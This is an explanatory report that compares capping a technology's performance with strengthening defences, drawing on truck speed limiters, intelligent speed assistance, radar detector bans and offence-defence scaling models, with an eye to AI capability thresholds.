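# Limiting a technology's performance or strengthening defences: past cases and AI capability thresholds

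## Performance caps and stronger defences as two answers to one danger

A government that wants fewer people hurt in crashes with heavy trucks can limit the trucks' speed. In Canada, the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 396/08* (2008) required owners to set the engine so that it could not drive the truck past 105 km/h. A government can instead leave the trucks' top speed alone and require the vehicles around them to brake automatically when a collision is close.

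When a useful technology can also do harm, people can limit the technology or strengthen defences against the harm. Governments and manufacturers have limited or banned equipment in at least seven such fields: vehicle speed, radar detectors, radio scanners that could pick up mobile phone calls, exported encryption, civilian GPS, exported computers and chips, and consumer drones. In each field, there were also ways to protect the people exposed to the harm. Legislators and AI companies now face a similar choice when they set thresholds on what an AI model may be able to do.

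On the roads, there is good evidence for stronger defences. For *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and US government bodies, matched equipment records for 98 million passenger vehicles to police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49.1% less often than cars without it, and 55.3% less often counting only crashes with moderate or worse injuries. The version that detects pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by only 8.5%. The system also brakes only the vehicle it is fitted to, so preventing a truck from running into a car requires fitting it to the truck as well.

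### Terms

A *performance cap* is a rule or built-in setting that stops a technology from exceeding a stated level of speed, strength, accuracy or reach, such as the 105 km/h limiter. The *defender* is whoever bears the harm or has the job of preventing it, such as other road users, police, network operators or the people who maintain software. A *defender upgrade* makes the harm harder to cause or less severe without changing the technology's performance. Automatic braking is a defender upgrade even when it is installed on the truck, because the truck can still go as fast as before.

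*Dual-use* technology serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that detect software flaws, since a maintainer and an intruder can run the same search. EU export law defines the term more narrowly, as covering items with both civil and military uses, according to EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*. The wider sense suits the seven fields better, because speeding and eavesdropping need not involve the military.

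A *ceiling* is a level that nobody may exceed. A *trigger threshold* is a level that anyone may exceed if they accept extra duties, such as testing, reporting or licensing. Ontario's regulation contains both. The 105 km/h setting is a ceiling. The weight at which the regulation starts to apply, a manufacturer's rating of 11,794 kg, is a trigger threshold, because an operator may run a heavier truck but must then limit its speed. Some speed rules impose neither. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires motor vehicles to have "intelligent speed assistance", which alerts drivers who exceed the limit, but the same article requires that drivers can still go faster and can switch the system off.

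A *proxy metric* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the danger itself. An official can check an encryption program's key length in a minute but has no comparable way to check what its users will hide with it. A *chokepoint* is a stage of production or sale with so few firms that a rule applied there reaches almost every user. Car manufacturing comes close, because the nine companies that supplied data to PARTS made more than 80% of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States in 2023. But a rule for factories leaves older cars as they are, so even a rule applied at a good chokepoint can take years to have its full effect.

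*Foreign availability* is how easily buyers can get an equivalent product from sellers the rule does not cover. A laboratory that cannot buy an American computer loses little if it can buy an equal one elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in charge of US export licensing, applies a formal legal test for this. Under BIS's *§ 768.2 Foreign availability described*, the foreign item must be comparable in quality, come from a non-US source, be available in fact, and exist in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective. BIS treats an item as available in fact if the buyer's country produces it or can obtain it from a third country.

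### Three measures that people call caps

A truck limiter restrains the thing that does the damage. If it works, the truck hits whatever it hits more slowly.

A radar detector warns a driver of police radar but does not itself injure anyone. A ban on detectors is a different sort of measure because it protects the enforcement of another rule, the speed limit. The ban can therefore be no more useful than that enforcement, and where police rarely measure speed, it changes little. Ontario's regulation has a small counterpart to this ban, since it names two devices that feed a truck's control module false readings of road speed or engine revolutions.

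Export limits on encryption restrict a protective technology. A short key makes a message easier to read, both for the intelligence service that wanted the limit and for any thief who obtains the message. Strict enforcement of such a limit, even with full compliance, can therefore lead to more harm than before.

### Accidents and adversaries

Drivers who run into stopped traffic do not intend to crash or look for ways around the brakes, and fog and wet roads do not adapt either. A defence that halves such crashes in one year will therefore probably keep halving them. Intruders, spies and smugglers look for gaps in a defence, so one that stops half of the attacks seen last year may stop a much smaller share once they find those gaps.

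A harm can be accidental even when people deliberately evade the rule meant to prevent it. Truck crashes are accidents, but a haulier who wants to deliver sooner has a reason to defeat the speed limiter. This is not hard, since Transport Canada estimated that changing a limiter's setting takes five to ten minutes and tools costing $1,000 to $2,000. The designers of a cap on an accidental harm therefore still have to plan for people who may adapt to get around it.

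### Four questions for each case

The seven fields can be compared by asking who limited what, which upgrade was available to defenders at the time, whether the cap held, and whether harm fell.

A performance cap may be set by a legislature, an agency or a manufacturer. Who sets it matters because a manufacturer can usually remove its own cap without anyone's permission.

The second question seldom has a yes-or-no answer. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed to give large carmakers until September 2031, two years longer than planned, to meet a stricter standard for automatic braking. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes the technology as already standard equipment on almost all light vehicles, but reports that 2025 models still had trouble at high speed and in poor light. *The Road Ahead for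 FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that the new standard requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in darkness. The regulator had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. An upgrade can be on sale everywhere and still be years from doing all that its supporters expect, and that matters when judging whether it was a real alternative to a cap.

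It is often easy to check whether a cap held. Québec Ministère des Transports' *Speed limiter Control Measure* describes how inspectors plug a portable reader into a port in the truck's cab and check that two stored values are both 105 km/h or less. Even if every truck in the province passed, these inspections would not show whether there were fewer crashes.

Answering the last question requires a comparison, because other things change while a cap is in force. PARTS found that newer generations of automatic braking prevented 53% of the relevant crashes, compared with 44% for older ones. If crashes fell after a speed-limiter law, better automatic braking might explain some of the drop.

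A cap can be obeyed without reducing harm, for several reasons. It may not cover the situations in which harm happens. Ontario considers a limiter properly set if it stops the driver from exceeding 105 km/h with the accelerator, so a truck that gathers speed down a hill still complies, as does one that reaches a stationary queue at 95 km/h. Users may also switch to equipment that the rule does not cover, such as a foreign product or, in Ontario, a truck built before 1995. Finally, the proxy metric may stop tracking the danger as the technology changes.

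The cap may also create a danger. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reported on a court case over Ontario's law in which a driver named Michaud testified to feeling "bound and unsafe" in a truck held below the speed of surrounding traffic. Other testimony cited research that uniform speeds are safer than mixed ones. Testimony against a law is weak evidence about its overall effect, but the danger is plausible, and it arises only if the limiter works.

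### The offence-defence balance

When there is an adversary, the choice between capping a technology's performance and strengthening defences depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether an equal gain in capability helps attackers or defenders more. Older work expressed this balance as a fixed ratio, such as 3:1 if an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the ratio can change as spending grows. For example, a wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a complete wall, because invaders can walk round it.

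They work this out for "zero days", software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Let a system contain *N* flaws, and let the attacker and the defender put in effort *A* and *D*, where one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The expected number of zero days is

$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \cdot \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

The number of zero days an attacker can expect is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the chance that the defender has missed any given one. If there are ten flaws and both sides invest equally, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days at one unit of effort each, 2.5 at five units, 0.9 again at nine, and none at ten. The number rises at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws, leaving the attacker more to exploit, and falls later because the defender has found nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive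 scaling, and they also find it in a model of ground invasions.

The formula also allows a comparison that they do not make themselves, between capping and upgrading. Suppose that both sides start at five units.

| Measure | Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Cap that binds only the attacker | 2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Defender upgrade | 5 | 8 | 1.0 |
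| Cap that binds both | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Cap that only the defender obeys | 5 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Better tools for both | 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Cap on the attacker plus defender upgrade | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |

A cap that limits only attackers helps as much here as an equally large improvement in defences. Few caps on dual-use tools are that selective. A cap that also limits defenders loses part of the benefit, and one that attackers evade while defenders comply is worse than no cap.

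These numbers come from a toy model, which assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, though in practice someone has to repair it. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern holds under reasonable changes to their assumptions, and that the defender gains if both sides tend to find the same flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises a more practical objection, that the favourable end of the curve depends on companies investing in defence. When *D* is zero, the attacker can use every flaw it finds.

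Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a different pattern for a warship that defends itself with interceptor missiles, with growth in the numbers of attacking missiles and interceptors favouring the attacker throughout. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target and every missile that gets through hits the ship, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, and a hundred against a hundred produce ten. Additional interceptors would eventually get in one another's way before they could block every path to the ship. Drones in a swarm can hover and take on several attackers in turn, so Garfinkel and Dafoe consider an eventual advantage for defence plausible in that case, but far from certain.

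Biology may be closer to the missile case. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) raises the possibility that even a very good protein-prediction model might fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study that judged that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity. Publishing information can help either defenders or attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) recounts the legal scholar Swire's argument that public source code helps defenders more than hackers because outsiders prompt repairs, whereas an army that publishes the location of its mines learns almost nothing in return.

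*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, since the term has several meanings (the incentive to attack, the extent of damage, the difficulty of an attack) and the aim is to push it towards defence in any case. The aim seems right, but a government deciding whether to cap a tool still needs to judge what happens when both sides get more of it. If that eventually favours the defender, a cap on shared tools can hold everyone at a dangerous intermediate level. If it favours the attacker at every level, better defences may never catch up, and the case for a cap is much stronger.

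### Using both

A government can cap performance and strengthen defences at the same time. The European Union's *Directive 2002/85/EC* (2002) requires goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes to carry speed limiters set at no more than 90 km/h. The EU also began to phase in automatic braking on new types of trucks and buses in November 2013, according to the German Federal Ministry of Transport's *emergency braking systems*, and kept the requirement in its 2019 regulation. A truck at 90 km/h has about 27% less kinetic energy than the same truck at 105 km/h, so the limiter leaves the brakes less energy to absorb. Automatic braking also works at 60 or 80 km/h, where the limiter has no effect.

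A cap can also be temporary, lasting only until a stronger defence is ready. But the defence can arrive late. The deadline for the American braking standard may move by two years, even though nearly every new car already has some version of the equipment. Whoever adopts a temporary cap has to decide beforehand how good the defence must be for the cap to end, and what happens if the defence is late.

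## Speed governors on trucks and cars

In 1923 voters in Cincinnati, Ohio, rejected a proposal to require every car driven in the city to carry a governor, a mechanical device to stop it from going faster than 25 mph. The vote was 92,427 to 14,012. Cars killed 103 people in the city that year, according to Cincinnati Magazine, and drivers generally ignored the city's 1917 speed limits of 8 mph in the business district and 15 mph in residential districts.

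Most of the arguments against the measure were about business. Estate agents expected property values to plummet, insurance executives expected premiums to soar, and opponents warned in one advertisement that the ordinance "builds a wall around the city", because no car without a governor could enter. Congressman Alfred G. Allen predicted that the courts would find it unreasonable and therefore unenforceable. Opponents also pointed out that a driver could shift into neutral and coast downhill as fast as the wheels would allow. They had $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, five times as much as the measure's supporters, whose $1,392.66 came entirely from one manufacturer.

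The business forecasts came from people with something to lose, and nobody tested them. The wall was a more serious objection, because a city could not order carmakers in other states to fit governors. It would have had to turn visitors away or let them in without one. Cincinnati went on to build parkways and highways and to confine pedestrians to pavements and crosswalks. These measures strengthened defences by making collisions harder to cause, without limiting how fast cars could go, although pedestrians bore much of the burden. Annual deaths still rose, to 157 by 1929 and 201 in 1934. Traffic was also growing, so the rise does not prove that governors would have saved lives.

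### What a limiter does to a truck

Governors came back on heavy trucks as software. *Evaluation of Ontario's Speed Limiter Program for Large Trucks* (Plonka, Byrne and colleagues, 2018) explains that the limiter is a setting in the engine control module, the computer that controls how much fuel the engine gets. When the truck reaches the set speed, the module restricts fuel injection so that the engine can't push the truck any faster. The Cincinnati opponents' point about hills still holds, so Ontario's officers may presume that a truck has no working limiter, whatever its settings show, only if it is travelling at 115 km/h or more.

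The case for a limiter rests on the fact that kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. For the same truck at 105 and at 120 km/h,

$$\frac{E_{105}}{E_{120}} = \left(\frac{105}{120}\right)^2 \approx 0.77$$

so the slower truck carries about 23% less energy. A truck of 36,000 kg has about 20 megajoules at 120 km/h and 15.3 at 105, and its brakes, or whatever it hits, must absorb all of that.

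Braking distance also grows with the square of speed. If two such trucks start to brake equally hard at the same point, one from 105 km/h and the other from 120, the second will still be moving at √(120² − 105²), or about 58 km/h, when it reaches the place where the first stopped. In practice it will be moving even faster there, because it also travels farther while its driver reacts.

The benefit is much smaller for most trucks. The limiter reduces the energy of a truck that would otherwise have travelled at 108 km/h by only about 5%, and it makes no difference to a truck in slow traffic.

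### The truck mandates

Australia began requiring speed limiters on new heavy vehicles in 1990, capping trucks over 12 tonnes at 100 km/h. A European directive of 1992 set limits of 90 km/h for trucks over 12 tonnes and 100 km/h for buses over 10 tonnes, and the EU extended the rule to lighter goods vehicles in 2002. Ontario and Quebec both began requiring limiters, set at 105 km/h, on 1 January 2009.

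In Canada, an industry group, the Canadian Trucking Alliance, called for a speed limiter mandate in late 2005. Most heavy trucks built since the mid-1990s had a limiter that the owner could switch on. Transport Canada's *Assessment of a Heavy Truck Speed Limiter Requirement in Canada* reported that 77% of North American fleet trucks were already running with one, at an average setting of 105 km/h. Large carriers had switched them on to save fuel and reduce crashes, so the mandate mostly affected small fleets and owner-operators, the drivers who own their trucks. This was an unusually easy starting point for a cap, because the hardware was in place, compliance saved money, and the biggest firms wanted the rule.

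There is surprisingly little evidence on whether the older mandates improved safety. Transport Canada's *Learning from Others*, a study of Australia, Britain and Sweden, found that neither Australia nor the European Commission had done research to justify the requirement before imposing it. Ten years later, none of the three countries had a study directly linking limiters to safer roads. British accidents involving heavy vehicles had fallen by 26% since 1992, but without a comparison group it is impossible to tell how much of the fall came from limiters rather than better vehicles, better roads or other changes over the period.

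Ontario could draw on a traffic simulation, commissioned by Transport Canada, that forecast the safety effects of speed limiters by scoring how often vehicles came dangerously close to one another. In light traffic, limiters set at 105 km/h improved safety, those set at 110 helped much less, and those set at 90 helped most. In traffic near a road's capacity, about 2,000 vehicles per lane per hour, limiters could reduce safety, especially around ramps, where vehicles merge and change lanes. In a simulation of one stretch of motorway near Toronto, limiters improved safety in 21 of 30 runs.

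### What happened in Ontario

For the province's transport ministry, Plonka and colleagues compared police-reported collisions in 2006–08, before the mandate, with those in 2010–12. They left out 2009 because the ministry had spent the first half of that year informing drivers and laid no charges. They calculated what share of all drivers whom police recorded as having done something wrong, such as following too closely or failing to yield, had been driving too fast. They used this share rather than a count of speeding collisions because the amount of driving may have changed between the two periods. They used drivers of all other vehicles as the comparison group.

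| On 100 km/h highways | 2006–08 | 2010–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Large-truck drivers at fault for speeding | 46 | 11 |
| Large-truck drivers at fault for any reason | 4,320 | 3,817 |
| Speeding share, large trucks | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Other drivers at fault for speeding | 1,544 | 1,117 |
| Other drivers at fault for any reason | 41,928 | 43,694 |
| Speeding share, other vehicles | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Large-truck drivers in any collision | 9,485 | 8,427 |
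| Other drivers in any collision | 83,103 | 88,815 |

Speeding's share of at-fault actions fell by 72.7% among truck drivers and by 29.7% among other drivers. In a statistical model of the same counts, factors affecting all drivers accounted for a fall of 31%, and factors specific to large trucks accounted for a further 61%. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 200 times.

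The first figure, a 73% fall, covers only one type of driver error, which was already rare, accounting for 46 drivers in three years. The number of truck drivers in collisions of any kind fell by 11.2%, and that figure doesn't account for how much trucks were driven. The recession of 2008–09 came between the two periods and may well have reduced road freight.

The numbers are also small in absolute terms. If speeding's share had fallen only as much among truck drivers as among everyone else, about 28 truck drivers would have been at fault for speeding in 2010–12, rather than 11. The improvement specific to trucks was therefore about 17 drivers over three years, on highways where more than 8,000 truck drivers were in collisions.

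Limiters may not have caused all of the change. Car drivers are an imperfect comparison group, as Plonka and colleagues acknowledge, because truck drivers spend far longer on the road and drive in all weathers. Buses, lighter trucks and trucks built before 1995, none of which needed a limiter, would have been a better match, but they were in too few collisions. The police coding is another weakness, because officers who know that trucks now have limiters may be less likely to record speeding as the cause.

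On Ontario roads with a limit of 80 km/h, speeding's share of truck drivers' at-fault actions fell by 59%, from 1.37% to 0.56%, while the share for other drivers fell only from 2.73% to 2.37%. This is good evidence against opponents' prediction that truck drivers would speed on these roads to make up lost time. In an American survey, 88% of fleet safety managers believed that their own speed-limited drivers did so. But a limiter set at 105 km/h still lets a driver exceed an 80 km/h limit by 25 km/h, so it can hardly explain much of the fall in Ontario. Whatever made truck drivers slow down on these roads, such as fuel prices, policing or company policy, may also account for part of the improvement on the highways.

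On the other hand, the measure probably misses the main benefit. A lower top speed makes collisions less severe even when the truck driver did nothing wrong, such as when a car pulls out in front. That benefit would show up in deaths and serious injuries, but there were too few of them to analyse separately. The evaluation therefore supports the conclusion that speeding by truck drivers became a rarer cause of collisions after the mandate and that limiters probably contributed, but it can't be used to estimate how many lives they saved.

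### Whether the limit held

Most Ontario truck drivers obeyed the speed limiter mandate. Before it took effect, Transport Canada found that about 59% of truck traffic on the province's 100 km/h highways was moving faster than 105 km/h. In the winter of 2015–16, enforcement officers measured 1,139 trucks and found 20.5% above that speed, with exactly 105 km/h the most common speed. The same survey found that 92% of 47 large buses, which didn't need limiters, were exceeding 105 km/h. Neither sample was representative, but the differences are too large to be explained by that.

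A minority of truck operators evaded the limit. Between August 2014 and August 2015, officers stopped 496 Ontario and Quebec trucks for speeding and tried to read their limiter settings. For 239 trucks (48%), the reading was the legal 105 km/h, even though the truck had just been going faster. Another 113 had higher readings, 138 gave no reading, and six drivers refused the check.

Plonka and colleagues treat the 239 cases as deliberate tampering. Some of the trucks may only have been going downhill, but the pattern of speeds is suspicious. More than half were travelling at 110 to 114 km/h, just below the 115 km/h at which officers could have laid a limiter charge whatever the display showed. The 48% is a share of trucks caught speeding, so it does not mean that half of all trucks had altered limiters. It does show a weakness in the inspections, because the stored setting is only a proxy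 for how fast the truck can go. An inspector who checks only the setting will pass a truck whose owner has found a way to make it go faster than the setting allows.

Other countries had the same trouble. Transport Canada reported an Australian estimate that 10–30% of heavy vehicles had altered limiters, and Swedish data suggested that 40% of heavy trucks exceeded their permitted speed. Officials in all the countries studied complained that they had too few inspectors. Sweden had only 200 officers who specialised in heavy vehicles.

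### Slower trucks among faster cars

The most persistent objection to limiters is that they make trucks slower than the cars around them. Drivers fear that cars will hit them from behind, or that they will be unable to accelerate out of trouble. The driver Gene Michaud raised this objection in the Ontario court case, after officers charged him over a limiter set to 109.4 km/h. A justice of the peace acquitted him in 2012, ruling that the law infringed the constitutional right to security of the person. A higher court reversed that decision the next year, the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the law in 2015, and the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear a further appeal in 2016.

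The collision data gives the fear little support. Other vehicles struck large trucks from behind in 10.03% of the trucks' collisions before the mandate and 10.47% after it. Plonka and colleagues did not test that difference for significance, but over the same years the share rose more among other vehicles, from 18.61% to 21.32%.

Some American states set lower speed limits for trucks than for cars, which allows a second test. Plonka and colleagues cite two studies of these differences. Sun and Garber compared limits over ten years and found no consistent safety advantage in having the same limit for both. Neeley and Richardson used 15 years of data and found more deaths where limits were higher, but no significant effect from the gap between car and truck limits.

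Hickman and colleagues compared American truck fleets and found that trucks without limiters had nearly twice the rate of crashes that a limiter could plausibly affect. The appeal court in Michaud's case admitted the study as evidence. But the companies chose whether to use limiters, and those that did may also have trained their drivers better.

These averages can hide local problems. Speed-limited trucks take a long time to overtake one another, and British and Swedish officials told Transport Canada that this held up traffic behind them. Britain bars such trucks from the outside lane of motorways with three or more lanes. On two-lane rural roads, car drivers may take risks to pass a slow truck. Plonka and colleagues could not study that danger, and Transport Canada wanted more research before drawing firm conclusions about it. The objection therefore looks weak against limiters in general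 but more reasonable for crowded ramps and two-lane roads.

### The American proposal and automatic braking

American trucking companies asked for a speed limiter rule in 2006. In 2016, NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, proposed one for vehicles above 11,793 kg. They considered maximum speeds of 60, 65 and 68 mph. They expected a limit of 65 mph, almost exactly Ontario's setting, to save between 63 and 214 lives a year.

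FMCSA and NHTSA withdrew the proposal in July 2025. Their notice of withdrawal, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025), lists automatic emergency braking as the first reason. The estimate of lives saved depended on how many crashes would happen without the rule. If more trucks brake automatically, fewer will hit the vehicle ahead, so there will be fewer crashes that a limiter could make less severe. The agencies concluded that regulation should wait until they could assess the braking technology with more certainty, and added that it might achieve the rule's aims better than a limiter.

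The regulators explicitly weighed a defender upgrade against a cap, and the first half of their argument is sound. An estimate from 2016 that ignored automatic braking probably overstated what limiters would do by the late 2020s. But a smaller benefit may still be worth having, and the agencies did not produce a new figure. The upgrade was also not in place. Fewer than half of new trucks in the heaviest class had automatic braking in 2020. In 2023, under orders from Congress, the agencies proposed requiring it on heavy vehicles, but this was still only a proposal when they withdrew the limiter rule. The large reductions in crashes that PARTS measured were for cars and light trucks, which stop in a much shorter distance than a loaded articulated lorry.

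The two measures also work together, since automatic brakes can stop a slower truck more easily. The American Trucking Associations and the campaign group Road Safe America suggested combining them, with a higher limit of 70 mph for trucks with automatic braking and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. An owner who wanted a faster truck would have had to buy these defences first. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which opposed limiters, was also wary of automatic brakes because false alarms can make a truck brake hard needlessly.

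Automatic braking was one of eight reasons for the withdrawal and may not have been the decisive one. The 2016 estimate of lives saved covered only milder crashes, and FMCSA and NHTSA had never managed to calculate how many crashes a limiter would prevent or cause. More than half the states allowed trucks to exceed 68 mph on some rural interstates, so a federal limiter would in effect have overridden their speed limits. Commenters argued that Congress had ruled this out when it repealed the national speed limit in 1995. The agencies were also under presidential orders to cut regulation. When FMCSA revived the plan in 2022, about 300 comments supported it and more than 15,000 opposed it, many of them from truck drivers worried about safety and pay.

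In the United States, owners can choose whether to switch on their speed limiters, and the companies that gain the most from the fuel savings already use them.

### Limiters that follow the posted limit

A fixed limiter does nothing on a road where the danger begins at 50 km/h. Intelligent speed assistance instead detects the current road's speed limit, using satellite positioning and a digital map, a camera that reads signs, or both. Passive versions warn the driver, while active versions restrict the throttle.

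Every new car sold in the EU since July 2024 has had to carry intelligent speed assistance (ISA), according to *New York mandates ISA for "super-speeders"* by Global NCAP, an international car safety organisation. Drivers can override ISA or switch it off, so it does not cap a car's performance. *EU Wants To Slow Down Fast Drivers Using Satellites In Orbit* (Hughes, 2026) reported that satellite-controlled limits could follow as early as 2030.

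The best-known American trial of speed governors began in 2022 with 50 vehicles from New York City's own fleet. In a later trial with 500 vehicles, speeding fell by 64% compared with control groups, and the city has since decided to fit the system to all of its more than 7,000 non-emergency vehicles. The control groups make this result more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison. But the drivers were city employees in their employer's vehicles, so they had good reason to obey the limits and little reason to tamper with the system. The trial also measured speeding rather than crashes, which should fall if speeding does, though probably not by the same 64%.

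### Caps for convicted and repeat speeders

Since 2024 American legislators, unlike the EU, have imposed active systems only on a few drivers with bad records. *A Record-Breaking Year* (2026), by Families for Safe Streets, a campaign group of crash survivors and bereaved relatives, lists nine jurisdictions with such laws: the District of Columbia (2024), Virginia and Washington State (2025), and Arizona, Georgia, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland and New York (2026). *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) also mentions New Mexico, which is not on the group's list.

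Most of these states have passed laws but not yet started their programmes. Virginia was the first to start, on 1 July 2026 according to Virginia DMV's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program (ISAP)*, and about 100 drivers had the device by November. Washington's programme begins in 2029. Miletich reported in *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers* that the Illinois governor signed a law in June 2026 covering drivers with two offences in a year. In November, Hurd described Illinois, Georgia and Maryland as still putting their programmes into practice.

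New York's law is not yet in force, although Global NCAP wrote that repeat offenders "will now be required" to fit the technology. Legislators passed it with the state budget on 26 May 2026, according to Streetsblog NYC (2026). The relevant part of *S. 9008--C* (New York State Legislature, 2026) takes effect a year after becoming law, counts only violations committed from then on, and expires in July 2032. It only permits New York City to set up a programme, so the city still has to pass its own law.

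The two states have different ways of deciding which offenders must use the device. In Virginia, a court decides after a conviction. Under the Code of Virginia's *Suspension of license on conviction of certain reckless offenses; restricted licenses*, a judge may order a reckless driver to use the device for 60 days to six months instead of suspending the driver's licence. If the driver exceeded 100 mph, the judge must impose one or the other. The driver must fit the device to every vehicle he or she owns and may not drive any vehicle without one. Tampering is a crime, and under the Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty* the device must record each tampering attempt and be able to report it within 24 hours. This is a much stronger check than Ontario's occasional roadside reading.

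New York would rely on speed cameras near schools. The owner of a vehicle with sixteen violations within 12 months would have to fit the device for a year, or longer after a repeat. Cameras identify the vehicle but not the driver, so the duty falls on the owner even if someone else was driving. The duty also covers the owner's other vehicles, but the New York provisions would not stop an offender from borrowing a car. Taxis and most shared company vehicles are exempt.

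Hurd reports that Virginia's device lets a driver exceed the posted limit by 5 mph for 30 seconds, twice per journey, to merge or escape danger. New York's law also requires a manual override. These allowances partly address the fear of being unable to accelerate out of trouble, and they are tight enough that the device still works as a cap. Some Virginia drivers reported that their device misidentified the road they were on. Such an error can be dangerous, because a car held to 35 mph on a 65 mph highway is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

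Such a cap is attractive because it affects only offenders, so it raises few of the commercial objections that sank the Cincinnati ordinance. The alternative is usually a suspended licence, and Families for Safe Streets estimates that 75% of suspended drivers keep driving. A device in the car may restrain these drivers better than a suspension does. Offenders also seem to prefer the limiter, and tend to choose it over a licence valid only for commuting. One of the roughly 100 offenders with limiters in Virginia has already been in trouble for trying to tamper with the device.

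The drawback is that the cap is imposed only after the offences, so it can prevent only the further harm that known offenders would do. According to the group's New York announcement, vehicles with 16 or more speeding tickets in a year are twice as likely to be in a crash that kills or seriously injures someone. If one vehicle in a hundred had such a record, a doubled risk would make those vehicles responsible for about 2% of serious crashes, and perfect limiters on all of them would not prevent most of the other 98%. The share may be higher for the most reckless drivers, those convicted of racing or of driving at more than 100 mph.

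Virginia's programme is five months old and has no crash results yet. New York's law requires the city to report by July 2028 on whether its devices have reduced speeding and crashes, but the programme will have run for at most a little over a year by then.

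## Bans on radar detectors

Most vehicles have no limiter that holds them to the posted speed, so the chance of a ticket is largely what deters drivers from speeding. A ban on radar detectors is meant to preserve that chance by outlawing a tool for evading enforcement, so the police are the defender in this case.

### How a detector warns a driver

A police radar gun transmits microwaves at a fixed frequency. Waves that bounce off an approaching car come back at a slightly higher frequency, and the gun calculates the car's speed from the difference:

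$$\Delta f = \frac{2vf}{c}$$

Here *v* is the speed of the car, *f* is the frequency of the gun and *c* is the speed of light. At 24.15 GHz, a frequency that American police use, a car at 70 mph raises the frequency by about 5,000 cycles per second.

A radar detector is a radio receiver tuned to the police frequencies, and it can pick up a radar gun's beam from further away than the gun can pick up the car. The gun relies on an echo, which weakens with the fourth power of the distance because the signal has to travel to the car and back, while the detector receives the outgoing beam directly, which weakens only with the square. Doubling the distance therefore leaves the detector a quarter of its signal but the gun only a sixteenth of its echo. The detector can also pick up a beam that an officer has aimed at a driver further ahead. In a Texas experiment, small transmitters set off detectors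 from up to half a mile away. A driver at 70 mph takes about 26 seconds to cover that distance, which is ample time to slow down.

### The American ban for trucks and buses

In May 1988 a group of safety organisations, police agencies and insurers asked the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), which then regulated trucking companies, to ban radar detectors in commercial vehicles. FHWA refused in November, saying that the states could enforce their own speed limits. The history of what followed comes from *Radio Association on Defending Airwave Rights v. Department of Transportation* (1995), in which the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a challenge to the eventual ban.

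Eight organisations, including the truckers' trade association, petitioned again in July 1990. They cited studies showing that tractor-trailer drivers were the most likely to use detectors and that those who used them were two to three times as likely to speed. They also said police now had equipment to find detectors inside vehicles. FHWA had still not acted when Congress used the 1992 transport budget to order it to propose a ban and invite comments.

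It received 26,454 comments. Supporters of the ban included 442 police agencies and 24 state transport and motor vehicle departments. Truck drivers and detector makers argued that drivers needed protection from faulty police equipment. RADAR, the detector industry's trade group, submitted a study that blamed most accidents on differences in speed between vehicles rather than on speed itself.

In April 1993 FHWA told Congress that it could not establish a direct link between detectors and truck crashes, or a clear relationship between existing state bans and truck safety. In September a Senate committee replied that it was "displeased" with the delay, and told the agency to find out whether detectors were more common in trucks that had crashed while speeding than in trucks generally. FHWA sent the rule to the White House budget office in October without doing that study, and issued the ban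 on 14 December 1993.

The rule prohibits drivers from using a detector in a commercial vehicle, or driving a commercial vehicle that contains one, unless the device is outside the cab and out of reach. It also covers detectors of laser beams and of "any other future speed measurement technology", so a manufacturer could not avoid the ban by changing wavelength. The Los Angeles Times' *Radar Detectors in Trucks, Buses Banned Under New Federal Rule* reported that the agency left penalties to the states and that a ban for cars was not under discussion. It also cited a 1992 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, that found detectors in 40% of tractor-trailers but only 4% of cars in seven eastern states.

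### Six conditions and $68 million

Without direct evidence, FHWA had to argue by inference. It said that the ban would make crashes less severe if six things were true:

1. Some truck drivers use detectors.
2. Those drivers travel faster than drivers without detectors.
3. Speeding trucks have more severe crashes than other trucks.
4. The ban reduces the use of detectors.
5. Reduced use of detectors leads to lower truck speeds.
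6. Lower speeds make crashes less severe.

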